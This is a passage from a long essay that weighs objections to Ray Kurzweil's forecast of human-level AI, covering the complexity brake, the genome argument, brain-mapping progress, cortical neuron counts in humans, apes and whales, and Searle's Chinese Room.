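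His better evidence holds the hardware constant. Elliptic partial differential equations describe, among other things, how heat settles in a solid object. To solve one, a computer divides the object into a grid and calculates a value at each point. For a grid with 64 points on each side, better algorithms cut the number of operations by a factor of 300,000 between 1945 and 1985. That is an improvement of about 38% a year, or a doubling roughly every two years. Another example is the Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies. For a signal of 1,024 samples, the obvious method needs 1,024², or about a million, multiplications. The fast Fourier transform of 1965 needs about

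(1,024 / 2) × log₂ 1,024 = 512 × 10 = 5,120

which is about two hundred times fewer.

These gains are real, and researchers have since measured large ones in AI algorithms, but the older examples are limited evidence for two reasons. First, such gains cannot continue indefinitely, because the grid has 64³, or 262,144, points and any program must calculate a value for each one. Second, the examples concern problems that mathematicians could already state exactly and solve slowly, whereas no one could write an equation for human intelligence and then look for a faster way to solve it. Kurzweil conceded that software improvements were less predictable than hardware improvements, and he said his forecast did not rely on further gains in efficiency.

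Kurzweil expected researchers to find the methods for human-level AI by studying the brain, the one system that already used them. Lanier had accused his colleagues of waiting for software to evolve by itself, although a decade of work on evolved programs had not improved software in general. Kurzweil answered that he did not expect human-level AI to come from a giant simulation of evolution or from a giant list of rules.

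### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked this plan in October 2011 in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article in MIT Technology Review. The magazine published Kurzweil's reply the same month, and a blog post, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), reprints long passages from both. Allen and Greaves pointed out that the law of accelerating returns is a description of past progress, not a physical law, and that such descriptions "work until they don't". They argued that running existing software faster would not help either, because human-level software requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", which scientists had only begun to develop.

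According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves considered three ways to get the software. Researchers could understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045.

Allen and Greaves called the main obstacle the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they typically need more specialised knowledge to describe it and more complicated theories to explain it. A computer's memory contains billions of identical transistors in regular rows. Evolution and experience, Allen and Greaves argued, have refined every circuit in the brain individually, so closer study keeps revealing more variation. They wrote that understanding the brain's neural structure was "getting harder as we learn more". They also thought that brain science advances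 irregularly, through discoveries that no one can schedule. One of their examples was long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons that are active together.

The complexity brake is a reason to expect knowledge to grow more slowly than any exponential, a case Kurzweil left out of his equations. In *The Complexity Brake*, the economist Arnold Kling says he thinks the same thing happens in cancer research and macroeconomics.

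But Allen and Greaves didn't measure the complexity brake. AI Impacts judged that their article offered too little support to evaluate its claims about the pace of progress, and that doing so would require comparable measures of achievement in brain science and AI. The history of science also has counterexamples. A reader of Kling's post pointed out that the world seemed hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. The brake matters most to someone who wants a complete account of the brain. An engineer who wants to reproduce what the brain does can ignore any detail that doesn't affect the result, though she first has to identify those details.

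Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book. He answered the point about physical laws by comparing progress to a gas. Physicists can't predict the path of any one molecule, but they can predict the pressure of the whole gas very precisely. Likewise, he argued, individual projects are unpredictable while computing as a whole follows a smooth trend. This is a fair defence of the price curve, which averages the work of a huge industry. It helps less with brain science, where progress may depend on too few discoveries for the surprises to average out.

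Kurzweil also answered that it was "simply impossible" for every circuit in the brain to have a separate design, because a person's DNA could not hold that much information.

### The genome argument

The genome is the full set of DNA that a person inherits. It is a string of about three billion chemical letters, called base pairs, with four possible letters at each position. Two bits are enough to record one of four possibilities, so the total is

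3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 million bytes

Kurzweil puts the human genome at about 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and one sequence, Alu, occurs hundreds of thousands of times. In 2005 he estimated that compression would leave 30 to 100 million bytes, of which perhaps two thirds described how the brain works. By his estimate, listing the connections in one adult brain would take a million times as much information as the genome holds. The genome must therefore contain a fairly simple procedure that produces a complicated brain. Kurzweil concluded that people could handle a design of that size, because engineers already maintained programs with tens of millions of lines.

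Kurzweil's figures for the compressed genome have changed. In his earlier reply to Lanier on Edge, he put it at 23 million bytes, smaller than Microsoft Word. In 2010 he used 50 million bytes, attributed half to the brain, and counted those 25 million bytes as a million lines of code. The compression is questionable because most copies of a repeated sequence have accumulated differences, which lossless compression must record. A different calculation gives a similar figure. Rands and colleagues, in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (2014), estimated the share of human DNA that natural selection preserves. That share would fit in about 60 million bytes before any compression.

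Kurzweil used the argument against the zoologist Thomas Ray, whom he quotes as saying that a system equivalent to the brain would take "billions of lines of code". Ray, in *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, mainly objected that Kurzweil had overlooked the unique nature of the digital medium. Kurzweil's line count is for the brain's design, whereas a figure in the billions better suits a grown brain full of experience. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-3, a neural network that predicts text, had 175 billion adjustable connection strengths in 2020, but the program that defines and trains such a network can be short. Kurzweil was right when he wrote in 2005 that human-level AI would be a learning, self-organising system and not billions of rules.

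### What a small genome proves

The biologist PZ Myers thought the whole argument misunderstood biology. His *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010) responded to reports that Kurzweil expected scientists to reverse engineer the brain within a decade. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," Myers wrote. He explained that a genome holds a set of molecular tools, along with switches that make cells respond to their surroundings, and that a brain comes from billions of cells interacting as an embryo grows.

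One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids that plays a role in the brain. By Kurzweil's reckoning, describing it should take about a dozen bytes. To understand what it does, biologists had to work out by experiment how it interacts with three other proteins, because nobody could deduce this from its sequence. Myers added that scientists could not yet even predict how a protein folds from its sequence. That was true then, but ten years later Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem for single proteins. AlphaFold 2 is a neural network trained on known structures, and it predicts accurately without a human-readable theory of how each protein folds. Myers also correctly forecast that no computer would derive a complete description of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence by 2020.

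Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, not one, and that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He was using the genome only to show that the brain's design is less complicated than people suppose. He added that the brain is highly repetitive. The cerebellum, which helps to control movement, contains a module of four types of neuron repeated about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, agreed about the repetition but said that each neuron of the cortex is also "as unique as a snowflake", in ways that matter and that the genome does not specify. He also denied that the information in a seed limits the complexity of what grows from it, just as the number of transistors in an Intel chip does not show that Microsoft Word is simple.

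The chip comparison fails in one respect. Word's complexity comes from programmers outside the chip, while what a brain takes in from outside is mostly experience. Kurzweil agrees that experience adds a great deal of information, as training data does to an AI system. Chance events in the womb also make every brain different. But people whose brains are wired very differently in detail can all think, so intelligence can't depend on one particular set of accidents.

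Myers is on firmer ground when he says that a genome means nothing without a cell to read it. The length of any description depends on the reader. If L stands for length in bits, the most that the genome argument establishes is

L(program for a newborn brain) ≤ L(genome) + L(simulator of a growing embryo)

The simulator must include the relevant chemistry and the starting contents of an egg cell. Its code might not be very long, but it would have to follow the important molecules in an embryo for nine months, which no computer can do. A practical program would need shortcuts, which might make it shorter or much longer than the genome. Kurzweil's limit therefore holds in principle, but engineers cannot use it to predict how long a practical program would be.

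The neuroscientist Anthony Zador did a similar calculation for a different purpose in *A Critique of Pure Learning and What Artificial Neural Networks Can Learn from Animal Brains* (2019). To pick out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A list of the targets of 10¹⁴ connections would then take

37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

which is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. The genome must contain rules for wiring a brain, since it has no room for a wiring list. Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck. It supports Kurzweil against the claim that every circuit has its own inherited design.

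Zador's conclusion is less encouraging for Kurzweil's timetable. A colt can walk within hours of birth and spiders hatch ready to hunt, so the genome's wiring rules must encode a lot of useful ability. Those rules evolved through selection among an enormous number of animals over hundreds of millions of years. The design's small size doesn't make it easy to find. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are 200 million bits, and the number of possible programs of that length is 2 to the power of 200 million, a number with about 60 million digits.

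Kurzweil could answer that researchers needn't search blindly, because they have working brains to study. His argument would then depend on brain science again. Myers had already objected in 2010 that Kurzweil gave no measure of how much scientists knew about the brain, how much they needed to know, or how fast they were learning it, so calling the growth of knowledge exponential explained nothing.

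### Copying a brain without understanding it

Lincoln Cannon, a writer who defended Kurzweil's side, thought Allen and Greaves had asked for too much. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), he argued that people could simulate a brain without understanding it if they had a sufficiently detailed scan. Scanning was improving exponentially, he argued, and if thought depends on the brain's pattern rather than its material, a detailed enough copy would think. He did not claim to know whether a Singularity would happen, but he thought people's slow progress in understanding the brain was a poor reason to predict that it wouldn't.

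Cannon's route is a bolder shortcut than Kurzweil's because it skips understanding what the parts of the brain do. Kurzweil wanted to learn how each type of neuron behaves, find the general pattern of connections in each region, and write programs that do the same job. He told Allen that he did not propose to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding its parts. Anyone who took Cannon's route would end up with a mind that they could copy and run faster, but they would have little idea how to improve it.

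Allen and Greaves had already argued that a scan of the brain's structure would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their comparison with a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from a complete anatomical diagram alone. Cannon agreed that a model must capture function as well as structure, but he saw no reason why scanners would improve only in spatial detail and not in recording changes over time.

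Kurzweil's yearly doubling for non-invasive scanning referred to resolution per unit of volume. Over twenty years, resolution would improve about a millionfold by volume, or a hundredfold by length. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow to detect brain activity, had a resolution of one to three millimetres in 2005, so it should have reached 0.01 to 0.03 millimetres by 2025, about the size of a neuron's cell body. In 2023, Feinberg and colleagues described a new scanner at Berkeley, among the best in the world, with a resolution of a little under half a millimetre. Kurzweil also expected robots the size of blood cells to scan the brain from inside its capillaries during the 2020s, but no such robots are in use.

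The real progress came from a destructive method. Researchers cut preserved brain tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice, producing a wiring map called a connectome.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Whole nervous system, 1986 |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, 2024 |
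| Mouse | about 70 million in the brain | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 2025 |
| Human | about 86 billion in the brain | A cubic millimetre of cortex, 2024 |

The worm *C. elegans* is the best test of whether a wiring map is enough, because biologists have had its map for forty years. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, set out to build a complete simulated worm but has not reproduced the animal's full behaviour. Randi and colleagues found one reason in *Neural Signal Propagation Atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They used light to activate neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The signals differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, partly because neurons also affect one another through chemicals that travel outside the mapped connections. This supports Allen and Greaves, because the anatomical map left out some of the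 ways neurons affect one another.

The fruit fly gives Cannon some support. Shiu and colleagues, in *A Drosophila Computational Brain Model Reveals Sensorimotor Processing* (2024), built a simulation from the wiring of the fly's brain and used the same simple rule for every neuron. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons would make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of the predictions. The team built the model without first working out what most of the neurons were for. But the model can't learn, and predicting the circuits behind feeding and grooming falls far short of reproducing everything a fly does.

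Kurzweil had forecast detailed models and simulations of the brain's several hundred regions by 2025. That year, researchers had models of many regions at various levels of detail, but nothing close to a working set for a human brain, and another year of work has not changed that. A reader of Myers's second post cited the neuroscientist Henry Markram as saying that a simulation of the whole human brain was possible in ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which grew out of Markram's plans, ran from 2013 to 2023 and ended without producing such a simulation. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. The 2024 map covers one cubic millimetre of the human brain's roughly 1.2 million.

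### The route that AI took

The AI systems of 2026 did not come from reverse engineering the brain. Their designers borrowed from neuroscience, but mostly from old and simple findings. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified mathematical neuron in 1943. Early image-recognition networks took their layered design from experiments in the 1950s and 1960s that used electrodes, not scanners, to study the visual system of cats. The usual training method uses calculus to work out how much each connection contributed to an error, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain does anything similar. In 2017 researchers at Google designed the transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, to improve machine translation. These systems were not based on Kurzweil's 2012 theory of the neocortex either.

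Much of the software needed for step four of Kurzweil's argument therefore came from outside brain research, the source he had named. He had partly allowed for this in his reply to Allen, where he described brain research as a way to speed up AI, much of which had advanced "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". This makes his forecast less dependent on neuroscience, but it also removes his main reason for the date. He had argued from trends in scanning and brain modelling that the software would arrive in the 2020s, and those trends will not be the reason if AI reaches human level by 2029.

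Allen and Greaves did no better. They were right that brain science would not provide the software in time, but they thought human-level software first needed a science of cognition. Machines have since gained, without such a science, many abilities that people once took as signs of intelligence. A commenter in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a forum discussion of their article, had objected that they treated copying human intelligence as a prerequisite. The commenter singled out one of their examples of what AI could not do, inferring that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. Language models now routinely make inferences like that, without anyone first having to discover how people make them.

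Defenders of the missing-method version can give up the claim about cognitive science and still say that the machines of 2026 lack some method that human intelligence needs, whether or not it can be found by studying the brain. But AI got this far through neural networks that grew very large as computing got cheaper, a method that Lanier had considered and dismissed in 2000.

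## Whether a larger cortex made humans different in kind

According to the threshold reply, enough added quantity produces a change in quality. The human brain served as an example of this long before anyone built large neural networks. Humans have language, science and art, while chimpanzees have none of these, and the most obvious difference between their brains is that the human brain is about three times as large. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, an interview for Fortune magazine (O'Keefe, 2013), Kurzweil said that language, art and science came from extra neocortex, an "additional quantity, which made this qualitative leap possible". He expects another leap when people connect their brains to computers and can use more neocortex than fits in a skull.

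In the same answer he called the added neocortex "the enabling factor", but an enabling factor may be only one of several things that a change requires. The threshold reply works only if the extra neocortex was enough by itself. If early humans also needed something else, a machine given more computing power might still lack it.

### A hierarchy of pattern recognisers

Kurzweil thinks quantity matters so much because of his pattern recognition theory of mind, the subject of his 2012 book. According to this theory, the neocortex consists of about 300 million modules of roughly 100 neurons each. Each module learns to recognise a pattern, and all of them run the same algorithm, whether they deal with sight, sound or abstract thought. The modules form a hierarchy, in which each level's outputs are inputs to the next.

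In a March 2014 TED talk, transcribed as *Ray Kurzweil on Get Ready for Hybrid Thinking*, Kurzweil explained how cortical modules recognise a written word. Some low-level modules respond only to the crossbar of a capital A. They send a signal to a module at the next level, which responds to the whole letter. A module above that responds to the letters of "apple" in order. Signals also travel downwards. Once A, P, P and L have arrived, the "apple" module makes the E modules easier to trigger, so a smudged mark that would normally be ignored now counts as an E. About five levels higher, a module might combine a fabric, a voice and a perfume, and respond when Kurzweil's wife enters the room. Ten levels above that are modules for irony and humour. Kurzweil says that these are no more sophisticated than the crossbar modules and that the complexity lies in the hierarchy beneath them.

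This explains how the threshold reply could work. A small cortex might need all its modules for sights, sounds and movements, whereas a larger one has some left over for patterns made up of other patterns. In *How to Make a Mind* (2013), an extract from the book, Kurzweil writes that the human neocortex has reached "a threshold of sophistication and capacity" at which the patterns deserve to be called ideas.

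The theory does not specify the threshold, which depends on how the modules connect. If every module had three others beneath it that served it alone, adding a level would take about three times as many modules, which is close to the difference between a chimpanzee's cortex and a person's. But Kurzweil's modules share their inputs. The same E modules, for example, serve every word that contains an E. A few extra modules at the top could therefore add a level, and a chimpanzee's cortex would have room for them, so its size would not explain why chimpanzees lack irony.

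### Objections to the theory

The psychologist Gary Marcus reviewed the book for the New Yorker in 2012 and thought that only the theory's name was new. The theory resembled the neocognitron, a layered model of vision from 1980, and even more closely a theory by the entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins. Marcus wanted to see a working program and pointed out that many programs of this general design already existed and had often performed poorly. In *Gary Marcus on AI*, an interview with Danaylov (2012), he also discussed his view that the mind is a kluge, a clumsy assembly of parts never designed as a whole. If that is right, having more of one part might not make up for lacking another.

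Kurzweil's theory could be true even if it is unoriginal. Marcus's complaint about performance was fair at the time, but layered networks with general learning methods have since done far better. Their success supports the idea of a learned hierarchy more than it supports Kurzweil, who in 2012 was unimpressed by neural networks and preferred other statistical methods he had used for speech recognition.

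The philosopher Colin McGinn was harsher in The New York Review of Books in March 2013. In a passage that Berfrois' *Mind Out* reprints, he observed that the theory reflects Kurzweil's career inventing machines that recognise words. McGinn argued that pattern recognition describes perception but leaves out most of the mind, including emotion, imagination and pain. He also accused Kurzweil of the homunculus fallacy, which explains a person's mind by treating parts of the brain as little people who see and recognise things.

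Joe Herbert, a Cambridge neuroscientist, disputed the second charge in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that groups of neurons do recognise and understand things, because the brain generates the mind "as wings enable flight". McGinn answered that wings don't fly, birds do. He may be right about the proper use of "recognise" and "understand", but the theory doesn't depend on those words. A module that fires when certain signals arrive could help with reading "apple" whether or not we say it recognises the word.

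McGinn's complaint about perception is more serious. Kurzweil describes in some detail how a hierarchy might read a word, but he explains reasoning mostly by adding more levels. His sketch of an artificial brain in *How to Make a Mind* includes a separate module to look for contradictions among its beliefs and another to search other fields for solutions to open problems. He presents the first as an improvement on people, who lack one. Even so, he does not expect these abilities to appear just because the brain has more pattern recognisers.

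The neuroscientist Christof Koch attacked the idea of a single repeated module in a review for the journal Science, writing that brains consist of "hundreds of distinct nerve cell types" and not of identical Lego blocks (quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*). *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) describes how researchers once assumed that a column of cortex contains the same number of neurons in every mammal, but later counts found that the density varies between species, areas and layers.

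Kurzweil's best evidence for a common algorithm is that one part of the cortex can take over another's work. In people born blind, for instance, the visual cortex helps with reading Braille. This suggests that different areas learn in similar ways. A circuit can also contain many types of cell and still be repeated across the cortex. But the threshold reply also depends on a human module working much like a chimpanzee's, because otherwise the human brain differs in design as well as size.

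### The human brain as a large primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel provided the best evidence that the design is much the same. She and Roberto Lent developed the isotropic fractionator, a method of counting brain cells. Researchers grind brain tissue in detergent until the cells break up and their nuclei float free. They stir the liquid until it is uniform, count the nuclei in a small sample and scale the count up to the total volume. A stain that binds to a protein found in neurons shows what share of the nuclei came from neurons.

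By this method, the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cortex. Among primates, brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.13, compared with 1.29 for other mammals. Ten times as many neurons therefore make a primate brain about 13 times heavier and another mammal's brain about 20 times heavier, so large primates fit many more neurons into a given weight. Humans follow the primate rule, and *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) reports that even the ratio of cortical neurons to those in the rest of the human brain is normal for a primate. It finds the human brain remarkable only for its total number of neurons.

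That total is less certain than it looks. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from the brains of four men. The 95% confidence interval for the average is

86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4 = 86.1 ± 13 billion

or roughly 73 to 99 billion. A second study, of five women, gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Counts of the cortex also disagree, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) lists averages from three studies of about 10, 16.5 and 21 billion. Kurzweil's 300 million modules of 100 neurons would need 30 billion, which is more than any of these averages.

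Human neuron counts are uncertain, but they are still higher than those of apes. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* (2015) gives whole-brain estimates of 28 billion neurons for a chimpanzee and 33 billion for a gorilla. The nine people in Goriely's two studies had between 62 and 95 billion, and none had cognitive impairment. If total neurons are the right measure and a threshold exists, it should lie between 33 and 62 billion.

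Elephants show that the total number of neurons in a brain is not the right measure of intelligence. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human figure. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, and only 5.6 billion were in the cortex. Before this count, it seemed possible that humans were more intelligent simply because they had the most neurons. Supporters of the neuron-count theory now concentrate on the cortex, where humans still have more neurons. This is reasonable, given what the cortex does, but they chose this measure after seeing the data, so the elephant is weaker support for their theory.

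| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.4 kg | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.6 kg | 37 billion (disputed) |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 3.2 billion (an older count gave 12.8 billion) |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 0.57 kg | 8–9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.45 kg | 6–7 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 0.09 kg | 1.7 billion |

### The pilot whale

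The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, may have more neocortical neurons than humans do. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues examined the brains of ten pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They used stereology, counting the cells in small, randomly placed tissue samples and scaling up to the volume of the whole cortex. They estimated an average of 37.2 billion neocortical neurons, almost twice the human figure obtained by the same method, and concluded that the number of neurons cannot explain why humans are cognitively superior to whales.

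Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, think such counts are far too high. An earlier team had used stereology to estimate that a minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues, who include Herculano-Houzel, applied the isotropic fractionator to half of one minke whale's brain and got 3.2 billion for the whole cortex. That is close to the 2.9 billion predicted by their formula for whales and their hoofed relatives:

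N = e^17.052 × M^0.600

where N is the number of cortical neurons and M is the mass of the brain in grams. The brains in the pilot whale study weighed about 3,600 grams on average, for which the formula gives 3.5 billion neurons, less than a tenth of the published count.

They attribute the difference to undersampling. Mortensen and colleagues counted about 200 neurons per whale, so each counted neuron represented nearly 190 million. Small random samples make estimates scatter in both directions, but the estimates for all ten pilot whales fell between 29 and 46 billion. A tenfold error would require something that biased every count in the same direction.

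The isotropic fractionator could also be wrong, since its stain does not mark every type of neuron. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues are reassured that their count of the other cells in the minke whale's cortex, 133 billion, roughly matches the older figure of 98 billion. But if the stain had missed 9.6 billion neurons, they would have been counted among those other cells and made up only 7% of the 133 billion, too few to detect with such a rough comparison.

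The lower figure still seems more likely for the minke whale, because the formula came from other species and predicted the result well. The formula is less certain to hold for dolphins. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* (2019) reports that dolphins have a denser cortex than deep-diving toothed whales, but Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues object that similar measurements give too little weight to the thick, sparse outer layer.

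If pilot whales have 37 billion cortical neurons, then having more than a human is not enough to produce language or science. A defender of the threshold reply could answer that whale neurons do less. Minke whale neurons have fewer branches and connection points than giraffe neurons, and may use some of their energy to produce heat. But the defender would then be conceding that the kind of neuron matters as well as the number. If pilot whales instead have 3.5 billion, humans have the largest count in the table, as the threshold reply predicts.

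Comparisons within a species are also inconclusive. According to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025), guppies bred for larger brains offer some evidence that more neurons improve performance, but a study of laboratory mice found no such effect. In people, indirect measures of neuron number suggest a moderate effect.

### Animal minds and the size of the leap

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". This gives Kurzweil only limited support, because the threshold reply requires that a quantitative change in the brain made the human mind different in kind. If human and animal minds differ only in degree, there is no qualitative leap for extra neocortex to explain.

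Much of the evidence since Darwin has narrowed the gap between humans and other animals. Mortensen and colleagues list tool use in apes, dolphins, elephants and birds, and magpies that recognise themselves in a mirror. Birds have no neocortex, yet crows and parrots solve new problems. This counts against Kurzweil's claim in his TED talk that animals other than mammals have fixed behaviours and cannot learn new ones within a lifetime. The corresponding part of a macaw's brain holds about as many neurons as a macaque's cortex, so the number of neurons may matter more than the neocortex, the structure Kurzweil singled out.

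Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that a real gap remains between human and animal minds. Many animals can learn about relations they perceive, such as one object being larger than another. In their view, only humans reason about relations between relations, as in the analogy that a kennel is to a dog as a nest is to a bird. Because a kennel looks nothing like a nest, understanding the analogy requires recognizing that each is a home. They thought this ability underlies human reasoning about hidden causes and other people's minds, and that neither language nor culture alone could account for it.

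In one common test, an animal sees two identical shapes and chooses between another identical pair and a pair that doesn't match. Neither pair contains the original shapes, so the animal has to match the relation "same". Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported in 2015 that hooded crows passed without training on that particular task. Penn and his co-authors had already argued that an animal could pass such tests by comparing how varied each pair looks, without a concept of sameness. That explanation is harder to apply to the kennel and the nest, but no animal has shown anything like the human range of analogies.

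Even if they are right about what changed in the mind, they haven't described what changed in the brain. A larger cortex might have been enough to make this kind of reasoning possible, or the reasoning might have needed new circuits, and neuron counts can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### What else changed

Some genetic changes in the human lineage added neurons. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation extended the brain's growth before birth and gave the cells that produce neurons more rounds of division. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported that the version of the gene TKTL1 found in nearly all living people but not in Neanderthals increases neuron production. Other researchers doubt this version's importance because some living people have the older one. Such findings fit Kurzweil's thesis because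 they show how a small genetic change can enlarge a cortex without redesigning it.

Other changes affected the neurons themselves. When researchers introduce SRGAP2C, a gene that only humans have, into mice, the connections between neurons mature more slowly and become more numerous. *Of mice and men* (2025) finds that the shape of the branches that receive signals distinguishes human neurons from those of mice, but mice are too distantly related to us for this comparison to show what changed after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

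Culture is the other main candidate for what made humans different. Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska (2024), in *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming*, doubt that brain volume is the best guide to what makes humans unique. They quote the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's remark that we stand "on the shoulders of a very large pyramid of hobbits". He means that people are clever mainly because they inherit what many ordinary minds have worked out.

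The timing favours a cultural explanation over a sudden leap. Kurzweil told O'Keefe that the last addition of neocortex came when *Homo sapiens* evolved, but our ancestors' brains had been growing for about two million years by then, and Neanderthal brains were as large as ours. *Storage of Information and Its Implications for Human Development* traces beads and ochre back as far as 300,000 years, while cave paintings, figurines and specialised tools became common only about 50,000 years ago. It adds that denser populations may explain the increase. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) analysed sequences of marks from the first modern humans in Central Europe and found that they could encode about as much information as the earliest forerunner of cuneiform writing. That forerunner appeared more than 30,000 years later, and modern science is only a few centuries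 old. People had large brains throughout, so brain size does not explain these delays.

Culture may also have helped to enlarge the brain. Neurons need a lot of energy, and Herculano-Houzel argues that our ancestors could sustain so many because they learned to cook. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* (2022) describes the process as a set of cycles that reinforced one another, some within an individual's development and others across generations. If so, the larger cortex was both a cause and a result of the other changes.

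The human case makes it plausible that language and science required a large number of cortical neurons, since no animal known to have far fewer has either. The evidence is limited because only one surviving species has language and science. It also does not show that having enough neurons was sufficient, since genes, development and culture changed along with their number. A machine may not lack culture, because its makers can train it on what people have written. Any change in the brain's circuits is harder to reproduce, because nobody knows exactly what it was.

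Kurzweil can still take some encouragement from the small difference in quantity. People have about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. At the recent rate of improvement in AI chips, computing per dollar grows that much in a little over two years. If quantity alone separates the two species, a machine with a chimpanzee's abilities and a design that scales as well as a primate brain would not stay at that level for long. But the condition about design matters, because evolution started with an ape's brain, which could already see, plan and learn from others. Evolution also never enlarged a brain while holding everything else constant. Engineers can do something close to that with a neural network, and some have reported emergent abilities, which appear in large models but not in smaller ones of the same design.

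## Arguments that no program can cross the gap

Some critics hold the in-principle version of the objection, that no computer program, however fast, can have what human minds have. If they are right, neither more computing nor better algorithms will complete step four of Kurzweil's argument, even if engineers find that larger networks gain new abilities.

Some of these critics conclude that a program lacks inner understanding or consciousness, whatever it does. John Searle, the best known of the critics, argued only that programs lack understanding. Others conclude that people can do things that no program can. Only this second group's arguments imply that machines will fall short of human performance.

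### Searle's Chinese Room

By the late 1970s, some AI researchers claimed that their programs understood a little ordinary language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle meant his 1980 reply to show conclusively that digital computers could never understand language or think. He imagined himself, an English speaker who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, *Chinese Room Argument*, the rules match some symbols with others, and he identifies the symbols "entirely by their shapes". People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers that look like a native speaker's, although he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

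The argument runs as follows.

1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their form alone, which Searle calls syntax.
2. Minds have thoughts that mean something, which he calls semantics.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning, as the man in the room shows.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough to give anything a mind.

Searle used this argument against Kurzweil in April 1999, when he reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. His new example was a Chess Room. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, but in principle a man who had never heard of chess could follow the same program on paper and beat a champion without knowing that he was playing a game. Searle also thought that expecting a simulated brain to be conscious was like expecting a perfect simulation of the stomach to digest a pizza. More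 computing power, he wrote, "moves us not one bit closer to creating a conscious machine". This directly contradicts the threshold reply, as far as consciousness is concerned.

Searle objected to the idea that a program could give a machine the power to cause consciousness. He considered the brain a biological machine and thought that artificial hardware made with some other chemistry could, in principle, have the same power.

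### Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil answered in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in May 1999, and at greater length in his 2005 book. His main reply is that the man in the room is only the central processor, a small part of the system. He wrote, "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," and argued that the understanding lies in the whole pattern of the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make while following it.

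Searle replied that the man doesn't understand Chinese because he has no way to get from the symbols to what they mean, and that the whole computer has no way to do so either. In his 1980 paper he had already suggested letting the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The man would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer relies on the disputed third premise. The room was meant to support that premise as an example of rule-following without understanding. But it shows only that the man doesn't understand, and Kurzweil's example of neurons shows that a whole can understand things its parts do not. Memorising the rules doesn't fix this, because a man who could run such a program in his head might have a second set of thoughts there that he couldn't report in English. That is a very strange idea, but memorising such a program would be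 at least as strange. So Searle's argument doesn't prove its conclusion. Kurzweil hasn't proved the opposite either, since he has shown only that the system could understand.

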